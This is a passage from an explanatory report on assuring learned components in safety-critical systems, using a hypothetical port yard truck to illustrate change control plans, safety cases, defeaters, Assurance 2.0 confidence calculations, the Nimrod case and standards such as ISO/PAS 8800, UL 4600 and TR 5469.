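In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, the methods for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

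The Machinery Regulation partly matches the FDA's approach. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, so a planned update does not qualify. But the definition sets no evidence requirements for planned updates, whereas the FDA expects the plan to set out test methods and acceptance criteria before the manufacturer trains the new version.

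A plan for the yard truck might let developers retrain the detector on images from the same port, but not replace the camera or raise the speed limit. Each new version would have to handle 710,000 recorded encounters that the developers had never seen, and miss no more people than the current version does in rain, at night or when people crouch. It would then start on one truck with a safety driver, and the port would go back to the old version if the scanner's log showed that the detector had missed too many people.

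Such a plan prevents developers from choosing an easier test after a bad result, but it does not reduce the evidence that each version needs. The FDA's guidance also allows for updates that a device makes automatically. For the truck, the automatic process would have to include the whole test, so a detector could collect new examples every day but could use what it learned only after passing.

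## Assembling and judging the safety argument

By now the port has test records, simulation results, a few proofs and a laser scanner, but none of these alone shows that the yard truck is safe enough. Engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The broader term "assurance case" also covers other properties, such as security.

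### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts from a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Each step also depends on assumptions, for instance that traffic in the port where the system operates will stay as it was during the tests.

Specialists call a reason to doubt any part of the argument a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, which could look like this in the port:

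- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. Last week, a truck failed to brake for a worker.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The people who labelled the test images overlooked workers standing in shadow.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. The test results are correct, but they all come from the summer and the truck will also work in winter.

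The developers of a safety case have to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a residual doubt. Answering one usually means adding claims and evidence, so safety cases grow large. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) examined six published cases and found an average of 144 claims, 110 pieces of evidence, 99 defeaters and about 20 residual doubts.

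### A compact case for the yard truck

The top claim is that within its stated operating domain, and with one named software version, the truck exposes the most exposed worker to a risk of death of at most 1 in 100,000 per year. That is 10 in a million, and the branches of the argument have to share it:

| Claim | Share of the yearly limit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The detector and scanner together miss a worker at most 1.5 times in ten million encounters | 6 in a million | The three claims below |
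| – The detector misses at most 2.5 workers in a million | | 1.2 million encounters without a miss |
| – **At most 5 per cent of the detector's misses also defeat the scanner (weakest link)** | | 59 staged detector failures, all caught by the scanner |
| – The scanner otherwise misses at most 1 worker in 100 | | 300 demands without a miss |
| The brakes fail at most 2.5 times in 100 million encounters | 1 in a million | Failure records for the parts, conventional analysis |
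| Steering errors and falling containers stay within their share | 2 in a million | Tipping calculations, steering tests, counts of needless stops |
| Scenarios that nobody has listed stay within their share | 1 in a million | No direct evidence; a low speed limit and near-miss reports help |

All the shares depend on the port's own figures for encounters, escapes and deaths, so these need evidence too.

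Writing the safety case down reveals a gap in the earlier plan. The detector test was set at 71 days on the assumption that the risk from missed workers could take up the whole risk limit, which would leave no allowance for risks from the brakes, the steering or the containers. If only six-tenths of the limit is available for missed workers, the test takes 119 days.

The 5 per cent figure is the weakest part of the argument because the port has to rely on staged failures to support it. A detector that just met its limit would need about 24 million encounters to produce 59 misses. If the true share were 20 per cent, the worker's total risk would be about 2.5 times the limit, even if every other claim in the table were true. The reserve for unlisted scenarios has even less evidence to support it, but much less of the argument depends on it.

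### Why multiplying confidence figures misleads

A reviewer who wants a single figure for confidence in the top claim might multiply the probabilities that each supporting claim is true, but this can lower the figure when favourable evidence is added. Suppose recorded encounters make the port 95 per cent confident in the detector, and a separate set of staged tests would justify 90 per cent confidence. Multiplying gives 85.5 per cent, which is less than the port's confidence from the recorded encounters alone. In a large case, the product can be low even when the evidence for each claim is strong, as a hundred claims at 99 per cent each multiply to 37 per cent.

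Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed an approach to safety cases called Assurance 2.0, used multiplication in earlier work but no longer recommend it for general use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, choose the calculation according to how the claims support their parent:

| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Example | Result |
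|---|---|---|---|
| Different evidence for the same conclusion, with independent weaknesses | Multiply the doubts | 95 and 90 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| Different evidence with largely the same weaknesses | Take the highest confidence | 95 and 90 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Each claim covers a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard | Average, weighted by each part's share of the concern | 90, 95 and 80 per cent, with weights of 60, 30 and 10 | 90.5 per cent |
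| Every claim has to hold | Multiply the confidences, or add the doubts if the claims may be correlated | Six claims at 95 per cent | 74 or 70 per cent |

The combined figure of 99.5 per cent is a clear improvement, but it assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore multiply it by the assessor's confidence in that independence. If that confidence is 90 per cent, the result is about 90 per cent, which is lower than the 95 per cent that the stronger evidence gave alone. The assessor should then keep the 95 per cent, because overlap with the weaker evidence does not make the stronger evidence worse.

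The weighted average can also mislead, because it measures how much of the total concern the evidence has removed, not the probability that the system copes with all three hazards. That probability can't exceed 80 per cent if the assessor is only 80 per cent confident about one of the hazards. A reviewer who needs the truck to be safe by day and at night should not let a good daytime result make up for a poor one at night.

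The yard truck's safety argument needs six claims to hold, covering the detector, the shared misses, the scanner, the brakes, the steering and containers, and the port's own figures. If the port has 95 per cent confidence in each claim, the six doubts of 5 per cent could add up to 30 per cent, so it can be sure of only 70 per cent confidence that all six hold. That figure doesn't allow for unlisted scenarios. To guarantee 95 per cent for all six, the port would need about 99.2 per cent confidence in each, which would lengthen the detector's test from 119 to 190 days. This requirement is cautious, because the top claim can still be true if one part narrowly misses its target and another exceeds its own.

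### How Assurance 2.0 judges a case

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess a case from four perspectives: whether it is logically sound, how probable its claims are, whether it survives challenge, and what risks remain. Reviewers first check that each conclusion follows from its claims and that the evidence supports those claims. They then look for defeaters, and only afterwards calculate a probability, so a high probability cannot make up for a flawed argument.

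The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This is more an ideal than a practical test, because a reviewer can check that the argument addresses every known doubt but cannot rule out new ones.

Authors also have to state separately the conditions that make each step valid. In the yard truck's case, the step from "the detector and scanner are each good enough" to "together they miss almost nobody" is valid only if the two seldom fail together. Many safety cases would leave a condition like this unstated. Here it is a claim that needs its own evidence, and treating it that way revealed the weakest link in the table.

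For each piece of evidence $E$ and claim $C$, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much better the evidence fits a true claim than a false one. One measure is

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The earlier test of 12 million encounters shows why this is useful. A truck ten times better than required passes it 74 per cent of the time, and one exactly at the limit passes 5 per cent, so a pass is about 15 times more likely with the better truck. If the port tests only by day, the better truck passes 89 per cent of the time and the one at the limit 30 per cent, so a pass is only 3 times more likely with the better truck. Passing either test gives the same record of 12 million successes, but the daytime record is much weaker evidence.

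It also helps to distinguish the truck's probability of failure from the port's confidence in the claim about it. For example, the port may claim that the truck fails at most 1.5 times in ten million encounters, and be 95 per cent confident that this is true. Bloomfield and Rushby allow the claim itself to include a failure probability, and assess confidence in the claim separately. This seems right for a learned component, because a claim that the detector is simply "correct" would be false.

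Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied it to the danger of people using AI for cyber attacks, and found that practitioners still had to propose their own thresholds. Calculating confidence also takes time. For a case with about 350 parts, Diemert and Weber estimate 13 hours with Certus, their own method, and 14 and 26 hours with two others. They assume an average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence, which is too short for a record of 1.2 million encounters.

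### Whether safety cases find faults

The best-known evidence about safety cases comes from one that failed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that it had missed the danger that caused the fire, which was fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. The people who compiled it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

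The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that this weakness is general, because people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias: they look for evidence that it is safe and discount evidence that it is not. This is a serious concern because the maker, who wants to sell the product, usually writes the safety case. But the Nimrod's safety case was careless, so we can't infer from it how often careful ones miss hazards, and Haddon-Cave recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them.

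Evidence in favour of safety cases is mostly indirect. Diemert and Weber counted 593 defeaters in six cases, so the people who wrote those cases did look for objections. The counts do not show how many of these defeaters led anyone to a real fault. A better test would be to plant known faults in several systems and compare how many of the faults reviewers find with and without a safety case.

The remedies for confirmation bias all aim to have someone argue against the safety case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how users of Assurance 2.0 write counterclaims and whole counter-cases. One engineer could have the job of arguing that the truck will kill a worker within a year. That engineer would probably look for failures shared by the detector and the scanner, where the official case is weakest.

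Counting the answered objections, or defeaters, is less helpful. In one scheme, an author who has identified ten defeaters and resolved eight reports "8|10". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the scheme does not define how much each resolved defeater should raise confidence. An author could also improve the score by adding trivial defeaters and resolving them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording how serious each defeater is and why it is in the case. Recording the reason is especially important when an author dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can then check the author's reasoning.

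Software can also suggest defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested whether large language models can find them in two safety cases. Their suggestions could help a team that has run out of ideas, but language models make many of the same mistakes, so a second model may miss the same defeater as the first. None of these remedies guarantees that a team will find every defeater.

### What the standards ask for

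The main standards for learned components do not set a required failure rate. Most accept a rate that the maker derives, and some of their methods hardly work without one.

Many industries start from IEC 61508. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that the standard's software tables do not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, and the truck's braking falls in SIL 2. That entry concerns AI that corrects faults, so it is debatable whether it applies to a detector, but it shows how little the standard offers someone who wants to use one.

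#### Road vehicles

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* finds that ISO 21448, the standard on functions that work as specified but not well enough, combines quantitative and qualitative elements in one safety argument. Makers use the standard to derive a tolerable rate of harm from the vehicle's behaviour, but this rate does not specify how often the detector may fail.

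ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), relies on a safety argument for each project rather than detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for such requirements. The document includes guidance on the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Makers must also re-evaluate the argument periodically while the vehicle is in use.

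According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already divided the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component. They object that the older standards do not provide this division for cars that drive themselves while a person stands by to take over. A maker therefore has to derive the error rates before applying the document, much as the port did for its truck.

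*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) adds that makers may have to adjust the requirements if the AI system cannot meet them. This is reasonable if another part of the vehicle compensates for the added risk, for example by lowering the speed. Simply relaxing the detector's target after a bad test would be dangerous, so a reviewer should check that the parts' shares of the risk still add up to the limit.

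UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims. It specifies what a maker's safety case must address but sets no limit on acceptable risk, so two makers could conform to it while accepting quite different levels of risk.

#### ISO/IEC's classes of AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers all industries. It is a technical report, which informs engineers but contains no requirements. ISO/IEC classify an AI component by its role in the system:

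| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the port |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A program that reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps to write the braking software |
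| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test scenarios |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that keeps trucks away from workers |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A program that estimates electricity use |

ISO/IEC also sort AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough, except at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function. ISO/IEC allow learning during operation only at level D, because the behaviour of a component that keeps learning drifts away from what its makers tested.

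The truck's detector belongs at level A1. Level C is for AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable, and the detector's failures are critical because the scanner misses one worker in 100. This is true even if the port calls the scanner the safety function. Whether the detector is in Class II or Class III depends on whether methods exist that reduce its risk enough. The safety case has to establish this, so it cannot use the class as evidence.

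The boundary between levels C and D is also hard to draw. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) designed a system to help people refuel ships with hydrogen. It predicts how a leak will spread, so that operators can act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration. They place the AI at level D because an emergency shutdown works independently of it.

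The shutdown is independent, but the forecasts are meant to make it necessary less often. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Level C therefore seems the better fit, and the choice of level matters because level C would rule out learning during operation.

Where nobody can prove that a core function is correct, ISO/IEC expect makers to derive an acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system. For a function that detects people, this failure rate and the desired confidence should determine the size of the test database. ISO/IEC warn that such tests give only a statistical bound on the error rate, not a hard upper bound, and that even the statistical bound depends on the test data resembling real use.

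A successor, TS 22440, will go further. Its first part will contain requirements, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body. The second part gives guidance and the third gives examples. BSI, the British standards body, reports that specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. The comment period on ISO/IEC's committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft in October, so makers cannot yet rely on it as a finished document.

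#### Industrial assurance

DNV publishes a recommended practice for assuring AI, RP-0671. In a related position paper, summarised in DNV (2026), it recommends four foundations: a model of the whole system, including its users; a division of the system's risks into manageable parts; claims linked to evidence; and assurance that continues as the system changes. These foundations describe how to build a safety argument but don't include a threshold for accepting it. Modelling the whole system suits the yard truck, because a study of the detector alone would miss the failures that the detector shares with the scanner.

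### Aviation

Aviation usually relies on careful software development, which suits learned components badly because their behaviour comes mainly from data rather than inspectable instructions. Delseny and colleagues think a reasonable first step towards certification is to consider only components that are trained on labelled examples and then frozen. They also want new rules to draw on the experience of machine-learning specialists and system engineers, just as existing aviation standards drew on practitioners' experience.

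The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach in its 2024 guidance, which adds "learning assurance" to the usual checks on development. Applicants must define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, and provide evidence that the model will perform well on data it has not seen. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them, but excludes learning during operation.

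This approach needs numbers more than ordinary software certification does, because "performs well on new data" means little without an error rate. The limit on that rate can be fairly loose where a pilot remains responsible, as with the camera that may miss 2 no-entry signs in 10,000. It would be far stricter for a learned component whose failure alone could destroy an airliner. Testing could not show that a component fails at most once in a billion flight hours, so designers would have to ensure that the component's failure alone could not destroy the aircraft.

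### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer cannot repeat every test, but a few questions expose common mistakes:

| Question | Mistake it can expose | How it could look in the port |
|---|---|---|
| Where, in what weather and among which people does the claim hold, and what stops the truck elsewhere? | The operating domain is not stated | The maker tested in a dry port and sells to a snowy one |
| Who collected the test data, and could they have the same gaps as the training data? | The tests come from the same distribution as the training data | Neither set of images includes a rain cape |
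| What shows that the safeguards do not fail together? | The authors assumed independence | Nobody has staged detector failures to test the scanner |
| Which software version produced each result? | The evidence comes from an older version | The 1.2 million encounters span four monthly releases |
| Which objections did the authors dismiss, and why? | Confirmation bias | The case records no objection that led to a change in the truck |

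If the answer is unsatisfactory, the port can often continue the project by changing the truck or narrowing the claim instead of collecting more evidence. For example, if a lower speed limit meant that only one in 50 struck workers died, the detector's test would take 12 days instead of 119.
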